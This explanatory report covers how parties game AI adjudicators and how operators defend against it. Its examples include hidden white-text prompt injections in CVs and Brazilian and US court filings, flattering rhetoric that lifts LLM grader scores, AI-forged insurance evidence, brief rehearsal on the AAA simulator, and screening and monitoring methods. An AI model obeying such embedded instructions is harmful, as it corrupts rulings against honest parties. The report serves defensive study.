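# Adversarial testing and behavioural monitoring as defences against parties who game an AI adjudicator

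## How parties game an AI adjudicator, and how the defences are meant to work

An AI adjudicator is an automated system whose output decides, or largely shapes, a ruling, a payment, a grade or an acceptance. Arbitration bodies, public agencies, schools and scientific conferences have used such systems. A party is a person, firm or AI model that the adjudicator judges and that gains from a favourable result. Parties learn what the adjudicator rewards, and some use that knowledge to game it. Gaming means changing the adjudicator's input to get a better result without improving the merits of the case. An exploit is a specific, repeatable way of gaming a given adjudicator.

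People have long gamed human judges, examiners and claims handlers. But one AI system may decide thousands of cases in much the same way, so an exploit that works in one case will probably work in others, and a party who can get the same model can practise on it in private. Using an AI also lets the operator attack its own system as often as it likes and keep a full record of every past decision, and the defences rely on both abilities.

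Many newer adjudicators are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to generate text. An LLM used to score, compare or rule on submitted material is called an LLM judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes two inputs, the samples under evaluation and a context containing the instructions, criteria and sometimes worked examples, and returns a score, ranking or choice. The party usually controls the samples and the operator controls the context, so a party games the judge by changing the samples in a way that alters the output but not the merits. Research on the security of these judges is still limited. Al Masoud and colleagues selected 45 of 863 works for detailed review.

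An AI adjudicator may issue the ruling itself or draft for a human who rules. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) collects imagined futures that include both AI judges whose rulings bind and tools that give judges an overview of a case while legal professionals keep the decision. In a scenario between the two, a tool reads both sides' files and proposes a settlement under a judge's supervision. In practice, the distinction depends on what the human does with the draft. A person can catch what fooled the machine by opening the original file, but mostly not by reading only the machine's summary. The insurer Zurich, for example, shows its claims handlers a rating of how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. The handler formally decides whether to refer the claim to investigators, but a clean rating lets the claim through faster, so a party who could secure one would already have most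 of what it wanted.

### The routes of gaming

The crudest method is the hidden instruction, or prompt injection. A party adds text to a submission to command the AI, often making it invisible to human readers. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV instructing the screening model to approve them for interview.

A party can also add persuasive wording that contributes nothing to the merits. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took mathematical solutions with deliberate errors and added rhetoric, such as flattery of the grader or a remark that the method matched reasoning the grader had approved before. The additions raised the scores of wrong answers by up to 8% on average, and all 14 models tested, which are now old, were susceptible to some degree. Gaming is also easier to identify in mathematics, where wording can't make a wrong answer right,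 than in law, where good advocacy is legitimate. Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a judge must be open to argument to give the parties a fair hearing, but must not side with the better advocate regardless of the merits. Persuasive wording therefore counts as gaming only where it gives the adjudicator no further reason to find for the party, which is hard to determine in a real brief.

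Fabricated evidence gives the adjudicator false facts without interfering with how it reasons. The clearest current examples come from insurance. Rosanes, in *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis*, describes a case in which someone copied a picture of a business owner's van from the company's social media page, used AI to add a crack to the bumper, and claimed £1,000 for repairs that never happened. A note from the law firm Debevoise, *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), shows how easily an image model can turn a photograph of minor car or water damage into one of serious damage. Zurich UK and the analytics company Quantexa found AI-made supporting evidence in about one in five fake claims, as TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'* reported in November 2026. That figure covers only the fakes that were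 caught, and Quantexa supplies the detection software, so it could be too low or too high. Aviva (2026), another large British insurer, also reports growing numbers of claims with generated images and doctored documents, particularly in motor insurance, but does not count them separately within its 18,400 suspect claims for 2025, worth £233 million.

A party can inflate its self-reporting without forging anything, by overstating a real loss, how ill a real patient is or the work it really did. British insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims in 2025, and exaggerated loss was the most common type with 26,900, according to industry figures in LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’*. The insurer Admiral reported that one in eight people admit to having exaggerated a claim. Because part of the claim is true, the operator has to separate exaggeration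 from genuine differences, which is the central difficulty in Medicare's payments to health insurers for sicker patients.

Finally, a party may test its submissions on the model beforehand or choose which model hears its case. It can run ten honest drafts through a copy of the adjudicator and file the one that scores highest, or bring its weak cases only where a lenient system will hear them. A party can also rehearse procedural moves. *LegalSim* (2025) simulates litigation between AI agents playing plaintiff and defendant. The agents choose filings and other moves, a rule engine checks that these are valid, and a simulated judge grants motions, allocates costs and imposes sanctions at set rates. The simulation is meant to find sequences of permitted moves that win by exhausting or outmanoeuvring the other side. No filing in such a sequence need contain anything false, so this kind of gaming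 is the hardest to detect from the submission alone.

### Why a language model may obey text it should only read

A hidden instruction works because a language model receives the operator's instructions and the user's input together as plain text, and nothing in the format marks one as an order and the other as material to assess. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from all the text so far. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, so it tends to carry out whatever instructions the text contains. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that operators can therefore build an application without writing code. The operator writes instructions in ordinary language, the software appends the user's input, and the model receives the whole as a single command.

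The definition above treats the samples and the context as separate inputs, but the model receives them as one string of text. A sentence in the CV written as an instruction can therefore affect the output as an instruction from the employer would. The human reader may never see this sentence, because the applicant can set it in the same colour as the page. The model usually still receives it, because the software that extracts the text usually ignores colour.

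A similar-looking problem in older software is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which tell the database engine in advance which part is data, so that it can never execute that part. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix, because they only ever predict the next token and do not separate data from instructions. Developers can mark the submitted text as data, screen for attacks, or train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions. Each of these makes an attack less likely to succeed, but none creates the hard boundary that a database has, and David C thinks it quite possible that nothing ever will.

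David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with powers that an outsider can talk it into using on the outsider's behalf. The main advice that follows is to limit those powers with ordinary software, so that a fooled model can do little harm. This is sound for an assistant that reads email, because the operator can deny it access to the bank account. It helps less with an adjudicator, because the power a party wants to control is the verdict, and an adjudicator must have influence over the verdict to do its job. The remaining options are to have a person or a second, independent check review the model's output before it becomes a decision, or to reconsider using a language model for the job, as David C advises for any system that cannot tolerate the leftover risk.

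### The defensive cycle

Defence is a repeated cycle in which the operator notices an anomaly or finds an exploit by testing, confirms it, repairs the system, tests again, and keeps monitoring.

Operators can detect gaming through outcome monitoring, the statistical analysis of past decisions for patterns that gaming would produce, such as one firm winning far more than its share. They can also use adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which they attack their own system, or invite others to, to find exploits before parties do. Operators often add intake screening, which checks each submission for signs of manipulation before the adjudicator reads it, and sometimes a planted signal, a secret marker that reveals a forbidden behaviour when it reappears. David C also recommends logging the model's full inputs and outputs, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts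 may show up first.

All of these defences have blind spots. A screen for known phrases misses rewordings, which are endless. Testers find only the attacks they think to try. Monitoring needs many decisions per party, so it can't detect gaming by a party with a single case. Totals can also stay nearly the same while individual results change. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, gives an example from a scripted wargame with AI referees. On identical dice rolls, a panel of four judge models reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rulebook had produced, but the number of passes changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out.

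**Confirm.** An operator can check a suspected hidden instruction or piece of empty rhetoric by running the submission with and without the passage and comparing the verdicts. One run of each is not enough, because a judge can rule differently on the same submission. Epstein had the same judge models rule a second time on the same actions and found that they changed 3 to 6% of outcomes when they could only adjust a figure from the rulebook, and 14 to 16% when they set the figure freely. Epstein has not yet shown that ordinary grading behaves the same way. If it does, at a rate of 15% about one harmless passage in seven would seem to have changed the verdict in a single comparison. The operator has to run both versions enough times to distinguish the passage's effect from the judge's own variation.

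Fabricated evidence calls for a different kind of check, because rerunning the model on a forged photograph only produces the same answer. Debevoise lists several ways to examine the object itself: photographs from different angles with a reference item for scale, original files, live video in which an adjuster directs the camera, and an in-person visit. These checks may still not establish intent. A claimant who overstated a repair bill may have lied or guessed too high, and an insurer alleging fraud has to show that the claimant lied.

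A **repair** is a change to the system meant to stop a known exploit. It might be a new instruction to the judge, a filter, further training, a demand for better evidence or a human check on certain cases. When a repair fails, it is usually because it blocks only the known example, such as a particular phrase, and leaves the underlying weakness in place. Warning the judge about manipulation is easy, but Hwang and colleagues found that such warnings removed only part of the effect of persuasive wording. A repair can also go too far and harm honest parties. Debevoise cautions insurers against measures that slow down or wrongly deny legitimate claims.

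**Retest.** The tester now repeats the exploit and measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that change the decision as intended. Repeating the old exploit unchanged proves little, so the test needs an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and redesigns the attack around it. Even if twenty attempts in a row fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is high enough for a party who files often to succeed sometimes. The same session should include honest submissions, since a system that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero.

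Monitoring has to continue after repairs because parties respond to them, and because their methods also change for other reasons. Aviva reports that motor fraudsters are moving away from staged collisions towards exaggerated repair, hire and injury costs. Across British insurers and all types of cover, however, detected cases of contrived incidents rose by 30% in 2025, so a monitor built around one company's experience could check for the wrong kinds of fraud. Trends in detection are also ambiguous. The number of fraudulent claims that British insurers detected fell by 2.7% in 2025, while their value rose by 14%. The fall in number could mean that fewer people cheated or that more of them went undetected.

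### Precision, recall and the base rate

A monitor's usefulness depends on its precision, its recall and the base rate of gaming. Precision is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real gaming. Recall is the share of real gaming that the monitor flags. The base rate is how common gaming is among all submissions. Precision is easier to measure than recall, because the operator can investigate the flagged cases, while measuring recall also requires knowledge of the cases that were not flagged. When a City of London police officer called the insurers' 93,900 detected claims likely "just the tip of the iceberg", the officer was in effect guessing that recall is low, which cannot be checked from the published figures.

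An invented example shows how the three interact. Suppose that an AI adjudicator decides disputes between evenly matched sides, so that a party should win about half its cases, and that one party has won 29 out of 40. If each case were a fair coin toss, the probability of 29 or more wins would be the sum of the binomial terms from 29 to 40,

P(X ≥ 29) = Σ C(40, k) / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0032,

or about 0.3%. That looks damning. But the operator did not pick this party in advance; it searched everyone. If 300 such parties each have 40 cases and none of them cheats, the expected number who reach 29 wins by luck is 300 × 0.0032, or about one. The chance that at least one does so is about 62%. An operator who runs this search should expect to find an innocent party at the top of the list.

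How much a flag means then depends on the base rate. Suppose further that gaming lifts a party's chance of winning each case from 50% to 75%. Such a party reaches 29 wins about 72% of the time, which is the monitor's recall. Precision is another matter:

| Parties gaming, out of 300 | Gaming parties flagged (expected) | Innocent parties flagged (expected) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | about 43% |
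| 6 | 4.3 | 0.9 | about 82% |
| 30 | 21.5 | 0.9 | about 96% |

The monitor is the same in every row, but where gaming is rare, more than half of its accusations would be false. False accusations can do serious harm, as they did to honest claimants in Michigan's unemployment system. Raising the threshold would protect more innocent parties but catch fewer cheats, and the monitor already misses most modest cheating. A party whose exploit raises its win rate only to 60% reaches the 29-win threshold about 7% of the time.

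All of this assumes that honest parties win half their cases, but many do not. A party may have a high win rate because it has strong cases, settles its weak ones, or hires good lawyers. Better advocacy alone can have a large effect. Suttle and Lillis gave LLM judges hard appeal cases with arguments written by other models, and assigned the advocates to sides at random so that neither had the better cases overall. The stronger advocates still typically won between 58 and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. At a 71% win rate, a party with a better advocate and no exploit would win at least 29 of 40 cases about half the time.

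More data solves only part of the problem. If the operator waits for another 40 cases, a party who was just lucky will almost certainly drop back towards winning half. A party with an exploit will probably do well again, but so will a party with strong cases, and someone has to read the submissions to tell those two apart.

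## The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which two sides agree to let an arbitrator decide their dispute. Courts normally enforce the decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit founded in 1926, administers such cases. In November 2025 it launched the AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards for a human arbitrator to revise and sign. The association at first restricted the system to two-party construction disputes decided on documents, without witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

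In May 2026 the system took claims of up to $25,000, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page shows that it has since opened to commercial disputes as well, still with two parties and documents only. The page doesn't give the number of cases decided, but it lists 17 arbitrators who work with the system. *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025) put that number at fewer than ten around the launch. In May the association planned to expand next to the many, mostly small disputes between health insurers and the providers they pay.

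### From filing to signed award

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500, outlines the dispute and states what it wants. The respondent then has ten business days to agree to the AI process, and if it refuses, the association refunds the fee. By agreeing to the process, both sides consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. The claimant files its argument and evidence, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies, with ten business days for each step. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties comment on the summaries.

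The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster. The arbitrator reviews the AI's summary of the key issues and comments on its analysis of them. The arbitrator also receives a draft award with brief reasons, and can approve, edit or rewrite it. The signed award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments. After that, the parties can ask only for corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

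The parties can catch misreadings when they review the summaries. A contractor who sees that the system has overlooked an invoice can say so before the analysis begins. But the parties never see the key issues analysis or the draft award, so they can't tell what influenced the draft or how much the human arbitrator changed. The rules also bar them from calling the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in later litigation. In practice, only the association can compare drafts with signed awards.

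A party may also be able to influence who signs. It can object to the arbitrator for bias, lack of diligence or another legal ground, and under the rules the association "will remove" an arbitrator to whom a party objects. The rules set no limit on objections and contain no test of whether one is justified. With only 17 arbitrators on the panel, a party who knew their habits could try objecting until it drew one who rarely changes a draft. This would be risky if the association noticed, because it can stop administering the cases of a party who breaches its standards of conduct.

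The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the association worked with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm. The system is built on OpenAI's models, according to a Verge article quoted in Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*. A model trained on past awards can also learn their leanings. Guadalupe, one of the lawyers writing with Er and colleagues, asks whether the awards might favour owners over contractors in home improvement disputes. A firm that has arbitrated many such cases already has its own collection of awards to learn from.

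The association claims cost savings of 35 to 45% and awards 20 to 25% sooner. It also told Akin Gump that it expected a typical case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. The midpoints of those ranges imply a time saving of about 44%, which does not fit well with the claimed 20 to 25%. If the parties use all the time allowed, a case without a counterclaim takes 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the time for comments on the summaries. The projection of 30 to 45 days therefore seems to depend on parties filing early.

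### Rehearsing until the model agrees

In March 2026 the association announced a second product, the Resolution Simulator. One party uploads its submissions and receives a non-binding simulated decision. The American Arbitration Association (2026) says the simulator uses "the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator", and suggests using it to develop a legal or negotiating strategy. That announcement covers construction disputes, and its press-wire version of the same day adds commercial ones. Neither mentions a limit on the number of runs.

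A party could rewrite its brief until the simulator rules in its favour, and then file that version. Smiley and Rogers, both on their own and with Er and colleagues, expect parties to do something similar with private "shadow" models that imitate the AI Arbitrator, a practice that would favour whoever has the best tools.

An invented example shows how much a party could gain. Suppose that it has a weak case and can write many versions of its brief, all with the same evidence. A quarter of the versions happen to suit the model and win 60% of the time, and the rest win 20% of the time. A version chosen blindly therefore wins 30% of the time:

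0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%.

Now the party tests versions in a simulator and files the first to win three simulated rulings in a row. Of all versions, 0.25 × 0.6³ = 5.4% suit the model and pass this test, while 0.75 × 0.2³ = 0.6% pass by luck. Nine in ten of the versions that pass therefore suit the model, and the party's chance in the real case rises to

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%.

If the party drops each version at its first loss, this takes about 24 simulated rulings on average. No version here wins more than 60% of the time, so "rehearse until it wins" is an exaggeration, but the party has nearly doubled its chance of winning without adding any evidence. Filing the first version to win a single simulated ruling would have raised its chance only to 40%, because many such wins are luck.

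The gain from rehearsing depends on how much wording affects this system and on the opponent's submissions, which the simulator does not have. A party can write a mock answer for the other side, but the real answer may contain a document or an argument that it didn't expect. The opponent can rehearse too, which cancels out part of the advantage. This is less likely where one side has hundreds of similar cases and the other has one, because the side with many cases can tune a template once and reuse it. Disputes between insurers and small medical practices could have this imbalance.

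Rehearsal can improve honest argument. A subcontractor who loses a simulated ruling because it never proved the delivery date can add the delivery note, and the real decision will then rest on better evidence. A subcontractor who loses every simulation may settle. In *Arbitration* (2026), the law firm Dechert advises parties to write for "AI readability", with clear headings, exhibits in a logical order and concise statements, and to do a trial run in the simulator. Most of this would help a human reader as well. Lawyers have long tested their arguments on colleagues before a hearing, but a colleague isn't a copy of the judge and won't review 24 versions of the same argument.

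Whether rehearsal counts as gaming therefore depends on what the party changed between the rejected versions and the one it filed. Adding a delivery note improves the merits as presented, but only rearranging sentences until the model favours the party, as in the example, does not.

The other reply is that a human decides. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026) stresses this and warns against confusing the AI Arbitrator with the simulator, which only supports planning. Human review is a real difference between the two. A person may not be swayed by the phrasing that changes the model's rulings, and if an arbitrator corrected half of the rulings changed this way, the gain in the example would fall from 26 percentage points to 13.

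But this protection depends on what the arbitrator reads. Richman and Sabbath, two of the lawyers with Er and colleagues, point out that an arbitrator who relies on the AI's determination without independently reviewing the evidence will miss more errors, while one who analyses all the evidence afresh may save little time or money. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) explains that the association's general guidance from March 2025 requires arbitrators to check AI outputs against primary sources and keep complete control of the decision. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* objects that the association has published no firm guidance on how deeply the human will review the submissions and the award. Both can be true, because a requirement to check does not specify how much checking is enough.

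A private copy is probably less accurate than the official simulator, because an outsider can rent a similar OpenAI model but doesn't have the association's instructions, labelled examples or full set of awards. The association can log, limit and study runs of its own simulator, but it can't see what happens on a private copy. If it withdrew the simulator, only parties who could afford to build a good copy would still be able to rehearse.

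### Choosing the model, or the moment

A party might also gain by choosing which model decides the case. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports a test on 99 customer disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. All three authors run or advise Kleros, a platform that sends disputes to randomly selected online jurors. They gave each model the instructions and decision rules the jurors had received. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the jurors' results.

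They then ran the same 99 disputes through the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, which gave the same result as its predecessor in 88. In the other 11, the winner changed from the consumer to the company ten times and from the company to the consumer once, so the company's share of wins rose from 86% to 95%.

Some changes are expected because, as Epstein found, a judge model can rule differently on a second reading of the same case. But chance is a poor explanation for the direction of the changes, because if each were equally likely to go either way, a split as lopsided as ten to one would occur only about 1.2% of the time. The models' written reasons suggest the shift occurred because the newer version held claimants more strictly to proving their case. In one dispute, a customer challenged a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. The older version found a strong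 initial case of fraud. The newer one accepted that Lemon's defence was weak, but ruled that the customer still had the burden of proof.

This way of gaining an advantage is hard to police because a lawyer could defend either ruling. A company could name the stricter version in its consumer contracts and win more often without submitting anything false or manipulative. The paper recommends panels of several models and Kleros offers panels of jurors, so its authors have an interest in the question, but they have published their data.

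Parties can't choose the AI Arbitrator's model, but they can choose whether to use the system and, to some extent, when. The association has issued release notes for version 1.6, so the software changes over time. The rules specify which edition of the rules governs a case, but not which version of the software. A company with many disputes could run a standard set of them through the simulator after each release and file when the results improved. A respondent could also use the simulator during the ten business days it has to decide whether to agree. Both sides must consent, which limits these tactics but also means that the cases the AI Arbitrator decides are not a random sample.

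The Wolters Kluwer article proposes that institutions disclose the model and version used in each case, keep lists of approved models and let parties challenge the choice of model. Disclosure takes little effort and would at least let the other side see when the model or version changes. Using a panel of models would reduce the effect of any single model's leanings, but not of a leaning they all share.

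### What the association has published, and what it could measure

The American Arbitration Association has published a good deal about its intentions. Its *AI Governance at the AAA* lists standards for its AI systems, including defence against external threats and active monitoring. Its *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* describes performance as "continuously monitored rather than assumed". One video in its *AI Arbitrator* series covers "rigorous testing" and feedback from arbitrators in the pilot, and another of the association's videos covers checks for reliability and bias. Bates and Torres-Fowler, two more of the lawyers with Er and colleagues, credit the association with being open about the model, the data and the testing.

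All of this bears mainly on whether the system handles honest cases well. The governance page doesn't give an attack success rate from adversarial testing, the share of drafts that humans overturned, or the results of repeat parties. The association also offers a technical overview and an article on the governance work behind the commercial expansion, where such details would naturally appear. The law firm Travers Smith has said that parties would be interested to know, for each case, whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision.

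The association could make the following measurements, and may already make some of them privately. The simplest is to compare every draft with the signed award and publish how often the arbitrator changed the winner or the amount, and which side benefited. A low rate of changes could mean that the drafts are good or that arbitrators accept them too readily. To tell which, the association could have a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases from the original files without seeing the draft. If the second arbitrators disagreed with 15% of drafts while the reviewing arbitrators changed only 2%, the drafts would probably be influencing the reviewers. Two arbitrators working independently also disagree sometimes, so the study would need a few cases in which neither sees a draft to measure how often that happens.

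Testers could measure the effect of wording by taking closed cases, rewriting one side's brief without changing the facts or evidence, and running both versions enough times to account for variation between runs. A harder test would let the tester search for the wording most likely to win, as a determined party would. Laboratory attacks on LLM judges suggest that some of these searches would succeed.

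Repeat parties are harder to study. As the example of 29 wins in 40 cases showed, innocent parties can have remarkable records, and here few parties may have as many as 40 cases. A party can also have a high win rate without any exploit if it agrees only to cases it expects to win. The association could compare a party's results under the AI Arbitrator with its results in traditional arbitration, or compare its results before and after a software release. A sudden rise in one party's win rate, but not in its competitors', would justify reading the briefs.

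Finally, the association could match simulator sessions to later filings and check whether parties who rehearsed win more often. They probably would even if rehearsal had no effect on rulings, because some would drop weak cases after a bad simulation. A fairer test would offer free sessions to a random half of the parties who have just filed a claim, and compare the two halves' results. Any difference could still come from better evidence as well as better-tuned wording, so someone would have to compare the early drafts with the filed ones. Users would have to consent, since the simulator is meant to be confidential, and heavy monitoring could drive the parties keenest to rehearse to private copies of the simulator.

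### Audits, sanctions and European law

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a more ambitious design, a cheap arbitration service in which AI decides most disputes and auditors check a sample of the decisions. When the system finds evidence that is very probably fraudulent, or another attempt to manipulate it, it adds a small sanction to the judgment. A losing party can pay a small fee to submit more evidence and have an automated system reconsider the case in more depth. They can pay a larger fee for review by human auditors, and can still go to court after that. Forethought accepts that present systems aren't fair and neutral enough for the full version. It suggests starting with a pilot in which the AI reaches its own conclusions alongside a regular arbitration that decides the case.

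Such a pilot would suit adversarial testing, because a successful attack would harm nobody. The small sanction is less convincing. Suppose that manipulation raises a party's chance of winning a $25,000 claim by ten percentage points, which is worth $2,500 on average, and that a party who is caught loses this gain and pays the sanction. If the system catches 80% of attempts, any sanction above $625 makes manipulation unprofitable, but if it catches 10%, the sanction has to exceed $22,500. An audit of one case in ten can catch at most a tenth of the attempts, so a small sanction would not deter manipulation if the audit were the only means of detection. The audit would still help to estimate how common manipulation is.

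Some larger sanctions will fall on innocent parties. An honest claimant might forward a supplier's document without knowing that it contains hidden text. The American Arbitration Association's existing power is blunter than Forethought's small fine, but it could deter a repeat party more because the association can refuse to administer that party's related cases as well as the case in question.

EU law may require part of this work. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, or if they do similar work in alternative dispute resolution. According to Akin Gump's summary, the provider, who develops the system, has to manage risks and meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The deployer, who uses it, has to apply the human oversight measures that the provider specifies, monitor the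 system, keep logs and report serious incidents. Whether the Act applies to a given arbitration depends on the arbitration's links to the EU, which the parties have to check. The Act as adopted in 2024 scheduled these duties for August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so operators need to check which date applies.

The robustness duty fits hidden instructions better than rehearsal, because a well-rehearsed brief is an ordinary input that the system processes as its designers intended. The duty to keep logs may be more useful against rehearsal. An operator that stores each input, draft and software version can rerun old cases after the system changes and see who would have won.

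## Hidden instructions in court filings in Brazil and Connecticut

In 2026, judges in Brazil and the United States began to punish the hiding of instructions in court filings, although polishing a brief until a model favours it may break no rule. Most of the cases come from Brazil, where many courts use AI to summarise filings and prepare drafts, and some of the tools check for concealed text. The American case comes from Connecticut, where the court did not use AI to review filings.

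### From Parauapebas to the Supreme Federal Court

In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará, was deciding a farm machine operator's claim for overtime and other pay. The court uses Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps judges and staff analyse filings and write drafts. A regional labour court in the south developed it, and the council that oversees the labour courts adopted it nationally, according to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*. Galileu issued an alert and blocked a suspicious passage when it processed the worker's petition, according to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*. The passage was in white type on a white page. The judge changed the colour of the type and found an instruction for any AI to contest the claim only weakly.

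On 12 May the judge fined the worker's two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim (about R$84,250), half the legal maximum. According to Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, the judge relied on the duty of good faith and on a provision of the civil procedure code against acts that offend the dignity of justice. The code normally leaves the discipline of lawyers to the bar, but the judge held that this protection covers legitimate advocacy, not sabotage. The judge also held that filing hidden text is an offence whether or not the text has any effect. In this case the text could hardly have worked as written, because the employer never filed a defence for an AI to weaken. The judge did not blame the worker, who won part of the claim.

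The Pará bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days while it investigated. In a joint statement reported in O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, they said they had wanted to protect their client from AI, had aimed the text at the opposing lawyers' pleading and not at the judge, and would appeal. The hidden text's wording supports their account of the target, since the opponent answers a claim. That is a poor excuse, but it exposes a gap in the defence. Galileu protects the court, but an opposing lawyer who pastes the petition into a commercial chatbot may have nothing to screen it for hidden instructions.

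Within days the problem reached the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), the highest court for non-constitutional federal law. GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026) reports that a group of lawyers told four of its judges about 11 decided criminal cases whose files showed signs of hidden instructions. The court's technical staff had also found such filings, and on 20 May its president, Herman Benjamin, ordered a police inquiry and an internal one. According to Jovem Pan's *STJ abre investigação para apurar uso de prompts de IA*, the instructions were meant to get filings past the checks that reject inadmissible ones.

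Benjamin said that the court's own generative tool, STJ Logos, was immune by design because its developers had given it specific commands that stop such tricks. The court added that layers of security had neutralised the attempts, and that it would record them in the case files, according to Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026). Neither statement came with test results. A command to ignore hidden instructions makes an attack less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that it fails, for the reasons David C gives. The court could check by running each filing from the 11 decided cases through STJ Logos several times with the hidden passage and several times without it.

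A judge in the state of Paraíba later imposed fines of R$32,800 on a lawyer, and in June an appeal judge refused to suspend them, PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reported. In September an STJ panel fined a municipality 10% of the value of its case because its attorney had signed an appeal containing a command hidden in white type, according to Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026). The Parauapebas judge, by contrast, had fined the lawyers but not their client.

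The first case at the Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's constitutional court, also came in September. The court's technology office alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin to two identical hidden passages in an appeal. In more than 400 words, they argued for the appeal and suggested an outcome. The lawyer had already admitted hiding them. Macia (2026) reports in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* that the lawyer cited distress that the lower courts had not examined the issue, and that Zanin said he does not use AI in his analysis. Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted for a fine of two minimum wages, or R$3,242. The case ended in that fine and referrals to the bar and federal prosecutors, according to an Estado de Minas article that also promotes a company's detector.

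Days later Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000. Bernardes reports in *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto para influenciar IA do STF* (2026) that this time the court's security system had found a concealed sentence in the header of a filing in a criminal case. The sentence was an instruction for a chatbot to refuse commands. It included no request for a particular ruling, so a tool that followed it would probably have produced a useless summary rather than a favourable one. The lawyer denied inserting it and claimed only to have filed a document that a colleague had prepared, according to Agência Brasil's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (2026), but Moraes did not accept this as an excuse.

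### How screening finds text that people can't see

A PDF stores its characters with details of how to display them, such as colour, size and position, and text extraction usually drops these details. Sagin recommends a check that any lawyer can do in seconds: selecting everything on the page and copying it into a plain text editor, where hidden passages become visible.

Automated intake screening does something similar, but keeps and uses the display details. The fullest official description is in the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), which the council addressed to the courts it supervises. The note advises them to record the text's size, colour, contrast with the background, position on the page and layer in the document, and whether anything covers it. The system can then separate text a reader would see from text that is tiny, faint,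 covered or off the page, and send only the visible text to the model. The council wants courts to keep the suspicious text, with its page and the technical reason for removing it, because it may be evidence. It also wants them to note the discovery in the case file so that both sides learn of it.

The courts have disclosed little about how their own detectors work, but in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe two that they built for the hiring platform hireEZ. The one that is cheaper to run first checks each piece of text against fixed rules, such as whether the type is smaller than 4 points, nearly matches the background colour, or leaves almost no ink on the page. A language model then reads only the passages that break a rule and judges whether someone hid them on purpose. The other detector gives a model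 a picture of the page and the extracted text, and asks what appears in the text but not in the picture.

A court could avoid the comparison by discarding the stored text, turning each page into an image and running character recognition on it, which would not pick up white type on a white page. But character recognition makes mistakes, especially on poor scans, and the Conselho Nacional de Justiça warns that images can also mislead it. Sagin adds that modern systems seldom work this way when a file already contains text.

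Much hidden text is innocent. Zhang and colleagues found that their cheaper detector often gave false alarms on decorative type, odd headers and fragments of watermarks left by conversion software. Court files also include scanned documents, which often carry an invisible layer of text that makes them searchable. Looking for commands isn't enough either, because lawyers constantly ask courts to do things. A detector for Brazilian filings has to distinguish an ordinary request to summon a witness from an instruction addressed to a machine.

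These methods detect concealment, which is only one means of manipulation. If the lawyer in Zanin's case had printed the same 400 words in black, they would have been ordinary advocacy, and no screen for hidden text would have flagged them. Such a screen would also miss anything else a party puts in plain view, including flattering or well-rehearsed wording, forged exhibits, one-sided accounts of the facts, and instructions to the AI deep in an annex that nobody reads.

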